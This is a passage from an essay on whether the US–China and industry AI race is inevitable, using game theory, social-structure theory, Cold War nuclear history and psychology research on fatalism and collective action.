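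However, the answer holds some things fixed, including the hill and the direction of the throw. It doesn't cover where the treat would have gone if she had thrown the ball the other way. Haslanger sees the explanation as useful partly because it shows how to get a different result, by throwing the ball elsewhere or catching it before it reaches the bottom.

Structural explanations of human behavior hold the structure fixed in the same way. Haslanger treats why the structure exists as a further question. A structural explanation can't show that the structure is permanent, because it takes the structure as its starting point.

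One of her examples is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and have no prejudices about which of them should work. They have a baby and can't afford childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75 percent of what men earn, so Lisa gives up her job. Other couples in their position tend to make the same choice. Employers then expect women to leave and trust them less with demanding, well-paid work, which helps maintain the pay gap for later couples.

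The AI race sustains itself in a similar way, since each developer's speed is part of the pressure on the others. But the explanation of Lisa's choice also suggests how that choice could change. Affordable childcare might keep her in work even if she, Larry and the pay gap all stayed the same.

The same is true of Jackson and Pettit's flask of water, their example of what they call a program explanation. Taking the flask off the flame would keep it from cracking, even though replacing a molecule would not.

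Philosophers disagree about how best to describe what structures do. Lauren Ross, building on Haslanger, treats a social structure as a causal constraint, while *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) criticizes both the constraint view and the program view. On either of those two views, we can use a structural explanation to work out what to expect while the structure lasts.

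If structure explains the speed of the race, neither a more cautious chief executive nor an appeal to one company's conscience is likely to achieve much. Remedies like these leave the structure as it is, so their likely failure doesn't show that nothing can be done, though people may conclude that it does.

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, found the same conclusion throughout the history of opposition to reform. He called it the futility thesis, the claim that attempts at change alter only the surface and leave the "deep" structures of society untouched. He contrasted it with the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform produces the opposite of its intended effect. He noted that the two are hard to argue together, since a measure with no effect can't have a bad one, and that different critics usually make them.

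Bessent's statement comes close to arguing both that pausing is futile, because AI will advance anyway, and that it is perverse, because a step meant to make Americans safer would put them at China's mercy. The two claims are consistent only if they concern different outcomes. An American pause might change who has powerful AI first without changing whether it arrives. But then American policy has a large effect on the race, and the question is how to use that influence.

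In the 1950s and 1960s, Hirschman's colleagues in Latin America spoke of "structural causes" that would defeat every effort at change. In *Underdevelopment, Obstacles to the Perception of Change, and Leadership*, Hirschman replied that many of these causes were ideological constructs, and that people noticed the old habits that persisted but missed the changes that were slowly accumulating.

A critic in the Mises Review objected that Hirschman classified arguments instead of answering them. Anyone who shares a proposal's aims but opposes it has to say that it won't achieve them, so almost every such objection will fit one of Hirschman's categories. The criticism is fair, since some reforms are futile, and Hirschman himself observed that progressives use the same arguments when they are out of power. The popularity of the futility thesis is a reason to ask for evidence each time it is used,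 but it doesn't make the thesis false.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

On the day of Bessent's remarks, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios. An obvious reply is that Anthropic will hire somebody else. Companies can similarly argue that if they stopped, their rivals would do the work.

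Stopping makes no difference only if someone else would build the technology just as soon and just as carefully. If they would build it later, or with more or less care, stopping could matter a lot.

Suppose five equal developers each provide 20 percent of all progress in AI, and one of them stops. Its staff, customers and investors go to the other four, which then make three quarters of the progress it would have made. By giving up its whole business, the developer has slowed AI progress by a quarter of 20 percent, or 5 percent. Five such effects add up to 25 percent, but if all five developers stop together, progress falls by 100 percent, because no developer is left to do the work of those that stopped.

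The sum is too low because each exit is measured with the other four developers still at work. In the example, each of those four adds 3.75 percentage points to its own 20. If no developer can add more than that, progress falls to 95% of its original level when one stops, 71.25% when two stop, 47.5% when three stop, 23.75% when four stop, and zero when all five stop.

| Developers that stop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
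|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress that remains** | 100% | 95% | 71.25% | 47.5% | 23.75% | 0% |

The first exit removes only 5 points, and each one after that removes 23.75. In general, if there are n equal developers and the others replace a fraction r of the work of one that leaves, a single exit slows progress by (1 − r)/n. If r is 1, every developer can truthfully say that its own exit would make no difference, even though a joint stop would end all progress.

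These numbers are invented and are not an estimate for the real industry. The fraction r would be lower if progress depended mainly on chips and data centers that rivals couldn't expand quickly. It would also be lower if rivals had been copying the leaver's ideas, because they would slow down too. It would be higher if progress depended mainly on skilled people and money, which can move to another company within months. It would probably rise over time as rivals expanded.

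A joint stop is also less effective if some developers are outside the agreement. If outsiders replaced 60 percent of the work of the five, the stop would remove only 40 percent of it. This matters a great deal for any agreement among American companies alone, given how close the Chinese developers are to them.

A developer's departure can also affect safety. If the developer that leaves was the most careful of the five, progress may slow by 5 percent and still become more dangerous. Careful developers often justify taking part by saying that others can replace their speed but not their caution, and they may be right about both. However, a careful developer also adds to the pressure on everyone else, so one that relies on this defense has to show that its caution does more good than its participation does harm.

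The arithmetic also leaves out a researcher's influence on other people. One researcher's labor is a tiny fraction of the industry's, and Coxon's departure can't have measurably slowed AI. But he resigned in public, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed his account of the danger, though Hubinger also said he believed the company was trying its best. Such statements could change what other people do even if Anthropic can easily fill the vacancy.

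### Who has a duty to organize?

If a joint stop can do what separate exits can't, somebody has to bring it about. *Responsibility and Global Justice*, by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), offers an account of who. Young argued that obligations of justice come from the social and economic processes that connect people, whereas most philosophers had assumed that people have these obligations only if they live under a common constitution. On her view, Americans and Chinese people could have such duties to one another without sharing a government.

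*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that Young's model drew on the campaign against sweatshops. People do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes, but they are connected to the workers who make them under bad conditions. Young held that everyone connected to a structural injustice shares a political responsibility to struggle against it collectively, which she distinguished from moral and legal responsibility.

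AI researchers, investors, customers and officials are all connected to the race. If Young is right, each of them has a duty to organize with others, not to stop the race single-handedly, so "I couldn't have stopped it alone" is a poor excuse. The fact that a rival could easily replace any of them doesn't remove that duty and, if anything, is why they need to organize.

Critics worry that this lets the worst offenders off lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* complains that Young's model plays down the guilt of the American people for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq. A similar worry applies to companies that lobby against AI safety rules. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of this, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. It would be odd to hold such a company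 no more responsible than someone who pays for a chatbot.

A more practical objection is that a duty shared by everyone doesn't bind anyone in particular. If ten million people share a duty to organize, and nobody can say how much each of them must do, each can leave it to the others without clearly having failed. One answer is to assign more of the duty to people with more power over the structure. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so it isn't hard to name the executives, major investors and officials who would have the greatest duty. But naming them doesn't make them act, and each may still prefer that another act first.

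### Does the problem repeat one level up?

A fatalist can accept almost everything so far and still object that organizing joint restraint is itself a collective action problem. Restraint might well benefit everyone, but organizing it takes money, time and political courage, and those who contribute nothing would benefit just as much. An authority that punished free riders would solve this, but somebody would have to create and pay for it, which may raise the same problem again. There is also no authority above the United States and China.

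Suppose, for example, that each of five developers gets 2 if they all race and 3 if they all pace. Inspections, with penalties for cheating, would hold all five to pacing, but would cost 2 in total. No developer will pay for them alone, since it would spend 2 to gain 1. If they split the cost, each pays 0.4 and ends up with 2.6, which is better than racing. But if the inspections will happen anyway, a developer does even better by letting the other four pay, because it then gets the full 3. If all five reason this way, nobody pays and the race continues.

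Now suppose the agreement takes effect only when all five developers have signed, and nobody pays until then. A developer that refuses to sign can no longer get 3 at the others' expense. It gets 2, because its refusal keeps everyone racing. Signing gets it 2.6 if the others sign and leaves it no worse off if they don't. Paying for restraint therefore turns out to be an easier collective action problem than restraint itself.

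The arrangement gives every party a veto, which one of them could use to demand better terms. It fails if any of the five really prefers racing, as a developer might if it thought the danger was small. It also assumes that inspections work. Still, the fatalist's argument requires the difficulty to be equally great at every level, and the arrangement shows that it need not be.

If the difficulty repeated without end, people could never have formed labor unions or large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on the cooperation of many employees, any of whom could do less and leave the work to colleagues. The repetition can also stop without a higher authority. In an assurance game, parties that are confident of each other's restraint have no reason to cheat, so they need good information more than an enforcer.

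The fatalist is right that "we should all agree to slow down" is not a plan, because it leaves out who will start, who will bear the burden, how the parties will detect cheating and what happens to a party that cheats. These questions are especially hard to settle between rival states that don't trust each other.

The fatalist's best argument may be that there is too little time. Han and colleagues found that the threat of retaliation does little to keep developers acting safely in a short race, and an agreement that takes five years to negotiate is useless if the decisive advances come in two. Fatalism about this race could therefore turn out to be correct, but that depends on how fast AI advances, how quickly governments can negotiate and how well they can check on each other. We can't infer any of these from the fact that competition drives the race.

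## Does believing the race is inevitable help to make it so?

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary case in which a false rumor spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. The depositors line up to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in the vault, the bank soon can't pay them. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

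Fatalism about the AI race could work the same way. The idle argument is a logical mistake, but a patient who believes it won't call a doctor, and may die as predicted. Merton also gave the example of two countries convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

Whether believing in an AI race can help cause one depends on which game the developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better move whatever a developer expects of its rival, so talk about the rival's intentions doesn't change its choice. In the assurance game, with the payoffs used earlier, a developer should pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 70 percent sure. Pacing has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.35, so it would pace. If a year of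 speeches about an unstoppable race then lowers its confidence to 60 percent, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too, which brings about the race the speeches predicted.

The same speeches would have made no difference to a developer that was 95 percent sure its rival would hold back, or to one that was only 30 percent sure and was going to race anyway. Talk matters most when a developer is close to the threshold between racing and holding back, and nobody knows how close real developers are.

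The developers don't even have to believe the speeches. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is willing to pace if it trusts A. But B has heard the speeches too, so A thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that a willing B would trust it. B will pace only if it is both willing and trusting, so A puts the chance of that at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is just under the threshold. A therefore races, even though it thinks B is probably willing to pace and probably trusts it.

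Race talk can also exaggerate the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The more a developer values winning alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will pace before it will pace too. If it values winning alone at more than 3, no assurance is enough, and it will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers act on the payoffs they expect, so a false belief about the prize could do as much harm as a false belief about the rival.

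### The case against race talk

Researchers raised this worry before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race *narrative* as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made a stronger claim in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote him as writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remained one. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and found that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story was in the West.

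The evidence about China is fairly good, at least for its published policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI applications through existing industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose development paths the country will "explore". The Chinese government had also made no concerted move to take central control of the country's computing power, as a state-led effort to build AGI would require.

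Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, complicates this picture in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He finds that Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri cautions that Beijing's internal debates are hidden, so scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and revisions to rules. Both accounts could be right, since a government can want to lead in AI, as it does in batteries, without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world.

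Abiri focuses mainly on what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In the same submission, OpenAI argued that a patchwork of AI rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to the military, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

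Companies have spent a lot of money spreading this message. According to Transformer, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians in 2024 that a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme. The article also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

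This kind of lobbying shows that race talk is useful to companies, but not that it makes China race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain how it could. American leaders speak of a race and invest accordingly. Chinese leaders take the investment as a sign of hostile intent and invest more themselves, which American leaders then treat as proof that they were right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson say that the race metaphor "manufactures" one, though elsewhere they say only that the metaphor may be self-fulfilling.

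They also describe how moving fast can create a close rival even if no one in China feels threatened. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. If knowledge spreads this quickly, an American developer that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. It can then cite their closeness as a reason to move even faster.

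There is less direct evidence that race talk has changed minds in China. Transformer reports one remark from a conference in Shanghai, which the China scholar Samm Sacks was attending when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but if it is typical, race talk in Washington weakens the people in Beijing whose support an agreement would need.

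The critics are also less independent of each other than one might assume from their number. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and the 2018 paper, as well as the research behind Transformer's article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. The article does disclose this, and it includes the foundation among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China.

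### One order, postponed for twelve days

An episode in 2026 gives some idea of how much talk of an AI race can influence policy in Washington. Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 setting up a voluntary government review of advanced AI models, but he called off the signing hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Under the draft, developers would have handed over models between 14 and 90 days before release (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, citing the New York Times).

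By June 2, a new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The review was delayed by less than two weeks and survived, though with a much shorter maximum length. Worry about what the new models could do to computer security seems to have outweighed worry about China.

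It isn't clear that a belief about China caused even the delay. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had pushed for the delay. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that would have faced the review. The race may have been Trump's real reason or just the most presentable one.

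When the heads of leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes this largely to his view of AI as a contest with China. Yet Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. Xi risked little by making his public statements, and they don't show that China would accept a joint slowdown, but a rival that had ruled one out would be unlikely to make them.

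### The reply that the rivalry is real

Defenders of the race frame think its critics mistake an unwelcome fact for a harmful story. The United States and China do compete for military and economic power, and both countries expect AI to matter in both areas. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. Support for this view extends beyond the Trump administration and companies seeking lighter rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

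The strongest version of the defense is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will grow, because the leader's better AI improves itself faster than the follower's. The leader can then use its research advantage to build weapons that nobody can resist. The doctrine also holds that a rival's present intentions hardly matter, because the rival will want to race once it understands the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to "wake up" to AGI, and he thought the United States should be well ahead when they did. He argued that a healthy lead could also be used for safety at the critical moment. That fits the formula s = D/e, in which a bigger lead allows more caution.

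Rendall and colleagues reply that this strategy assumes China would do nothing while its rival approached total superiority, but China might attack first. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead to improve safety. Arbel and Tokson doubt the doctrine's premise, because returns to research usually diminish and a follower can start improving its own AI the same way.

Evidence about China also supports the defenders. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese government commitment of a trillion yuan to AI and robotics. The companies, though, were spending far less than American ones when Transformer compared them. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But China has had trouble buying advanced chips, so the lower spending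 may not mean its companies are trying less hard.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing seldom say the US should race even if that provoked China into racing too. More often they say that China would race regardless. The whole dispute depends on this premise, because if it's false, American talk of a race may be creating a rival rather than just describing one. Rendall and colleagues reject the premise. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

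Even if everyone is racing, they may be mistaken about what they will gain by it. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, describes an imaginary event where champions play fierce chess but all the prizes are for checkers. The players really are competing, but they are responding to incentives that don't exist. American companies are certainly racing, as their own employees describe in *Pacing the Frontier*, and nobody could stop them by calling the race a fiction. The claim of fiction is most plausible when applied to the narrower belief that the American and Chinese governments are both trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world.

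### Two races against rivals who were far behind

The United States has twice built nuclear weapons in a hurry because it overestimated a rival. Both cases help show what happens once the mistake is discovered.

The Manhattan Project began with refugee scientists' reasonable fear that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. In 1942, however, German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research program. The Americans and British didn't know this, and by mid-1944 the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people.

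In November 1944, an American intelligence team went through the papers of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The Manhattan Project had never had a serious rival in the race for a bomb, yet it did not slow down. It tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

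The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. In a 1985 memoir he recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most of the workforce didn't know they were building a bomb, let alone whether Germany was building one too.

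A belief about a rival was therefore enough to start the Manhattan Project, but the project could continue without that belief. By 1944 it had other purposes, money had already been spent on it, and there were people who wanted to see it finished. The project also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Stalin greatly expanded his small program after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

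The second case is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Over the following year, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election.

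The estimates were badly wrong, and the United States was ahead. In February 1961, a few weeks after taking office, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he could find no gap. By September, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high.

The administration expanded the missile program anyway. When the buildup ended in 1967, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had hardly any in 1961, but by 1967 it was building them rapidly, and by 1970 it had more than the United States. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He blamed a pattern of action and reaction in which each side prepared for what the other *might*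 do.

McNamara's explanation is close to Merton's, but it is incomplete. The Soviets had their own reasons to build, including the humiliation of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and their military and its factories would have wanted more missiles in any case. Kennedy had also promised to close the gap, and it's hard for a new president to cancel missiles on the grounds that his opponents were right. Khrushchev's boasts complicate the explanation further, because the claim of a gap came from the Soviets as well as the Americans.

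In both cases, the buildup continued after good information arrived. Neither case shows that the original decision was foolish, since assuming in 1942 that Hitler had no bomb program would have been a terrible gamble. If the AI race does rest partly on a mistaken belief about China, correcting it will do more good before the money, careers and election promises are in place than afterwards, though much of that is already in place in the United States.

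### What psychologists have measured

The historical cases concern beliefs about a rival. Psychologists have studied how people respond when they think an outcome is certain or their own efforts are useless, which is closer to fatalism.

Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost published two experiments in 2002 on whether people come to like what they expect. Before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, and varied the stated chances of George W. Bush and Al Gore winning. The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable partisans rated it, even if he belonged to the other party. Nonpartisans didn't show the effect. The second experiment, with 203 students and a possible change in tuition fees, found a similar effect among students who had a lot at stake.

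Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) studied how people react to restrictions on freedom, such as lower speed limits. If people thought a restriction was certain to come into force, they tended to play down its costs and accept it. If they thought it was very likely but might still fail, they resented it more than people who hadn't been told it was coming. The experiments were small and measured attitudes, so they are weak evidence on their own. But they suggest that people react differently to "this will probably happen" and "this will happen", even when the difference in probability is small.

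That would make "inevitable" an unusually powerful word in arguments about AI. A voter who hears that the race will probably continue might want to fight it, while one who hears that nothing can stop it might start to see its advantages. It is harder to say whether the same applies to executives, because Kay and colleagues studied outcomes for which their subjects weren't responsible, and the head of a frontier developer helps to decide how fast AI advances. Such a person may still find it comforting to believe that they have no say in it.

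Psychologists have also studied what makes people join collective action. Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) combined 182 effects from earlier research in a meta-analysis. Group efficacy, the belief that a group can solve its problem by acting together, had an average correlation of about 0.34 with collective action. Identification with the group and a sense of injustice had similar correlations. A correlation of 0.34 means differences in group efficacy account for about 12 percent of the differences in action, which is respectable in psychology but leaves most of the differences unexplained. Many of the studies also asked people what they intended to do, and people attend fewer protests than they intend to.

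Climate change is the nearest parallel, another collective problem about which many people despair. Adam Mayer and Keith Smith (2019) found in European survey data that people who saw climate change as unstoppable were less willing to change their behavior or pay to limit it. That might mean fatalism discourages action, or that people who don't want to pay find fatalism convenient.

Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum (2017) avoided this problem by running experiments. They had some participants read that individual actions make no meaningful difference to the climate and others read that they do. The first group felt less moral obligation to save energy and, in one study, reported using more of it a week later. This is one of the few results about behavior, though it relies on people's own reports.

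Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test and found weaker results. They tried eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the climate made people about 12 percent more willing to share information on social media. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious online task that funded tree planting, and several led them to do less. So a message that spreads well may not increase people's effort, and may even reduce it.

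No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing that the AI race is inevitable changes what developers, officials or voters do. The evidence from studies of elections, speed limits and the climate makes it plausible that such talk reduces public resistance. It is weak evidence about the few hundred people whose decisions matter most, because they know more about the subject than the studies' participants did, have far more power over the outcome, and many of them are paid to race.

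### Inevitability as a call to action

Describing the structure of the race probably doesn't always make people passive, because the people who describe it, like the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, are often trying to get others to act. A structural explanation can show someone who has been blaming one greedy executive where effort would do more good.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find a similar determinism in one text from each of three camps that agree on very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt superintelligence, presents catastrophe as almost certain unless governments act together. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats technology and free markets as the only path to prosperity. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms to marginalized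 people, expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that each camp uses its claim of inevitability to mobilize people.

Oldenburg and Papyshev go too far when they call MIRI's position fatalistic. "This will happen unless we stop it" is a warning, and it makes sense only if the speaker thinks stopping it is possible. The same is true of DAIR's view. Andreessen's position is stranger, because he has to explain why anyone should fight regulators if progress is bound to win. All three texts avoid fatalism by making their predictions depend on what people do. But that condition can get dropped when a warning is repeated, and a reader who remembers only that disaster is nearly certain may give up. Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed the texts and not their readers, so they can't tell us how often this happens.

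Too much optimism can do harm too. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions made people less motivated to reduce them than a pessimistic one did, because it left them less worried. In the assurance game, false confidence can lead a developer to choose the worse option. Suppose optimistic speeches convince a developer that its rival is 90 percent likely to pace, when the true chance is 40 percent. The developer paces, for an expected payoff of 1.8, when racing would have given it 2.2. If the rival then races, the developer will be harder to persuade next time, even by someone with better evidence.

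Stopping a self-fulfilling belief therefore takes more than a better story. Merton doubted that education or good will would be enough, and looked to changes in institutions. Bank runs became rare in the United States after Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933. Insured depositors may still hear rumors and even believe them, but they have little reason to join the line because they will get their money back either way.

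The equivalent in the assurance game would be to protect a developer that paces while its rival races. That developer gets 1 in the original table. If some arrangement raised this to 2, say by exposing the rival's cheating early enough for the developer to catch up, pacing would never do worse than racing. It would do better whenever there was any chance that the rival would pace too. Even a developer convinced that the race was inevitable would then have no reason to join it.

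## Are competitive structures made by people, and can they be remade?

After Congress introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, American bank depositors had less reason to join a run, so they didn't need to become braver to leave their money in the bank. Some social theorists think that people could change most competitive structures in a similar way, and that they overlook this because long-standing structures come to seem natural.

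In *False Necessity* (2004), first published in 1987, the Brazilian philosopher and politician Roberto Unger tries to explain why societies have their current arrangements without denying that they could have had others. He distinguishes a society's routines, such as elections and wage bargaining, from its formative context, the basic institutions and assumptions that shape those routines. On his account, a formative context begins as a truce in a fight over how to organize property, work or government, reached when one group wins or everyone tires. Companies, courts and families then plan around the settlement. After a generation or two, its terms look like requirements of any modern economy, and the book's title refers to the mistake of treating them as laws of society.

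Unger points out, for example, that the rights to control a business, take its profits and sell it are separate, and that the law could give them to different people. Many people assume that a market economy needs companies whose owners hold all three. AI developers have experimented with separating these rights. OpenAI for years gave control of its business to a nonprofit board and capped what investors could earn, and Anthropic lets a trust with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors.

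On this view, as Perry Anderson explains in *Roberto Unger and the Politics of Empowerment*, no inner logic holds the parts of a formative context together, so people can replace one part without waiting for a revolution. They may do this without intending to, because a dispute over something routine can suddenly turn into a dispute over the structure. For instance, a dispute over who pays for a data center's electricity can become one over who decides whether to build it.

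Unger also thinks that some structures are easier to revise than others. A company can amend its charter at an ordinary meeting, but a hereditary caste system has no procedure for abolishing it. By that standard, the contest between the United States and China is hard to revise, since the two countries have no settled procedure for changing its terms.

Unger believes that escalation is always possible because people have a permanent capacity, which he calls negative capability, to think and act beyond any context they live in. But a permanent capacity can't explain why some structures collapsed within a few years and others lasted for centuries. Negative capability is a reason to doubt that the race is unchangeable, but it doesn't help much in estimating the odds of changing it.

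### Rules and the resources behind them

The historian William Sewell offers a more detailed mechanism in *A Theory of Structure* (1992), which defines a structure as rules and resources that sustain each other. The rules, which he calls schemas, are mostly unwritten assumptions about how to do things. The resources are anything that gives people power, including money, equipment, knowledge and loyalty. Sewell complains that social scientists talk about structures as if they were a building's girders and human action only its outer skin.

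One of his examples is the stacks of Hudson's Bay blankets that Kwakiutl chiefs collected on the Pacific coast of Canada. The blankets could keep people warm, but under the rules of the potlatch, a ceremony in which chiefs gave away their wealth, they could also win a chief prestige, marriage alliances and military power. Everyone could see from those gains that potlatches were worth holding. People eventually abandon a rule that stops bringing in resources.

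The AI race has a rule of this kind, roughly "build a better model before your rivals do". Investors fund companies that follow it, the companies spend the money on chips, and revenue from the next model persuades investors that the rule was right. A few expensive failures could weaken the rule, and so could a large source of money that rewarded something else.

Sewell thinks change can come from the ordinary working of structures, because people apply familiar rules in unfamiliar places and can't fully predict the results. An official who has supervised banks may try the same methods on AI companies. People can also interpret the same resource in different ways. Workers learned in the factory to accept private property, but Marx thought they could also learn there that production was a collective effort. Similarly, a large data center helps its owner race, but it also gives a regulator a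 convenient place to count chips.

A rule is weak if the people who oppose its use control the resources, as OpenAI's nonprofit board discovered in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and used it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

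Sewell suggests that how long a structure lasts depends more on its depth, meaning how far people take it for granted, than on its power. Grammar changes slowly because speakers hardly notice it and would gain little by altering it. Governments are very powerful, but people argue about them constantly and often overhaul them. Capitalism is unusual in being both powerful and deep. Even its failures strengthen it, because when a company collapses, other companies buy its equipment cheaply and carry on.

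People argue about the AI race all the time, so by Sewell's test it is fairly shallow. But it rests on the practice of putting money wherever it will earn the most, which few investors question. A plan that asks companies to pass up profits indefinitely has to work against that practice, while one that makes reckless development unprofitable, for example through licensing or liability for harm, can make use of it. Sewell offered depth and power as a rough guide based on a few cases, so the test is weak evidence on its own.

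### Does anarchy force states to compete?

Licensing and liability need a government to enforce them, and there is no government above the United States and China, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Structural realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz was the most influential, argue that anarchy leaves each state to look after its own security, which they call self-help. They expect self-help to produce distrust and arms races whoever leads the states.

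In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt accepted that states live in a competitive, self-help world but disputed that anarchy explains it. He argued that anarchy and the distribution of power don't determine which states a state fears. Americans worried about Soviet missiles but not British ones, and American power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbors of the United States. Wendt attributed these differences to what states have come to expect of one another.

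To show where these expectations come from, he imagines two actors who both want to survive and are meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. The other guesses what the gesture means and responds, and the first then interprets the response. If each keeps doing things the other finds threatening, both learn to treat security as a contest. If they keep reassuring each other, they can learn to trust.

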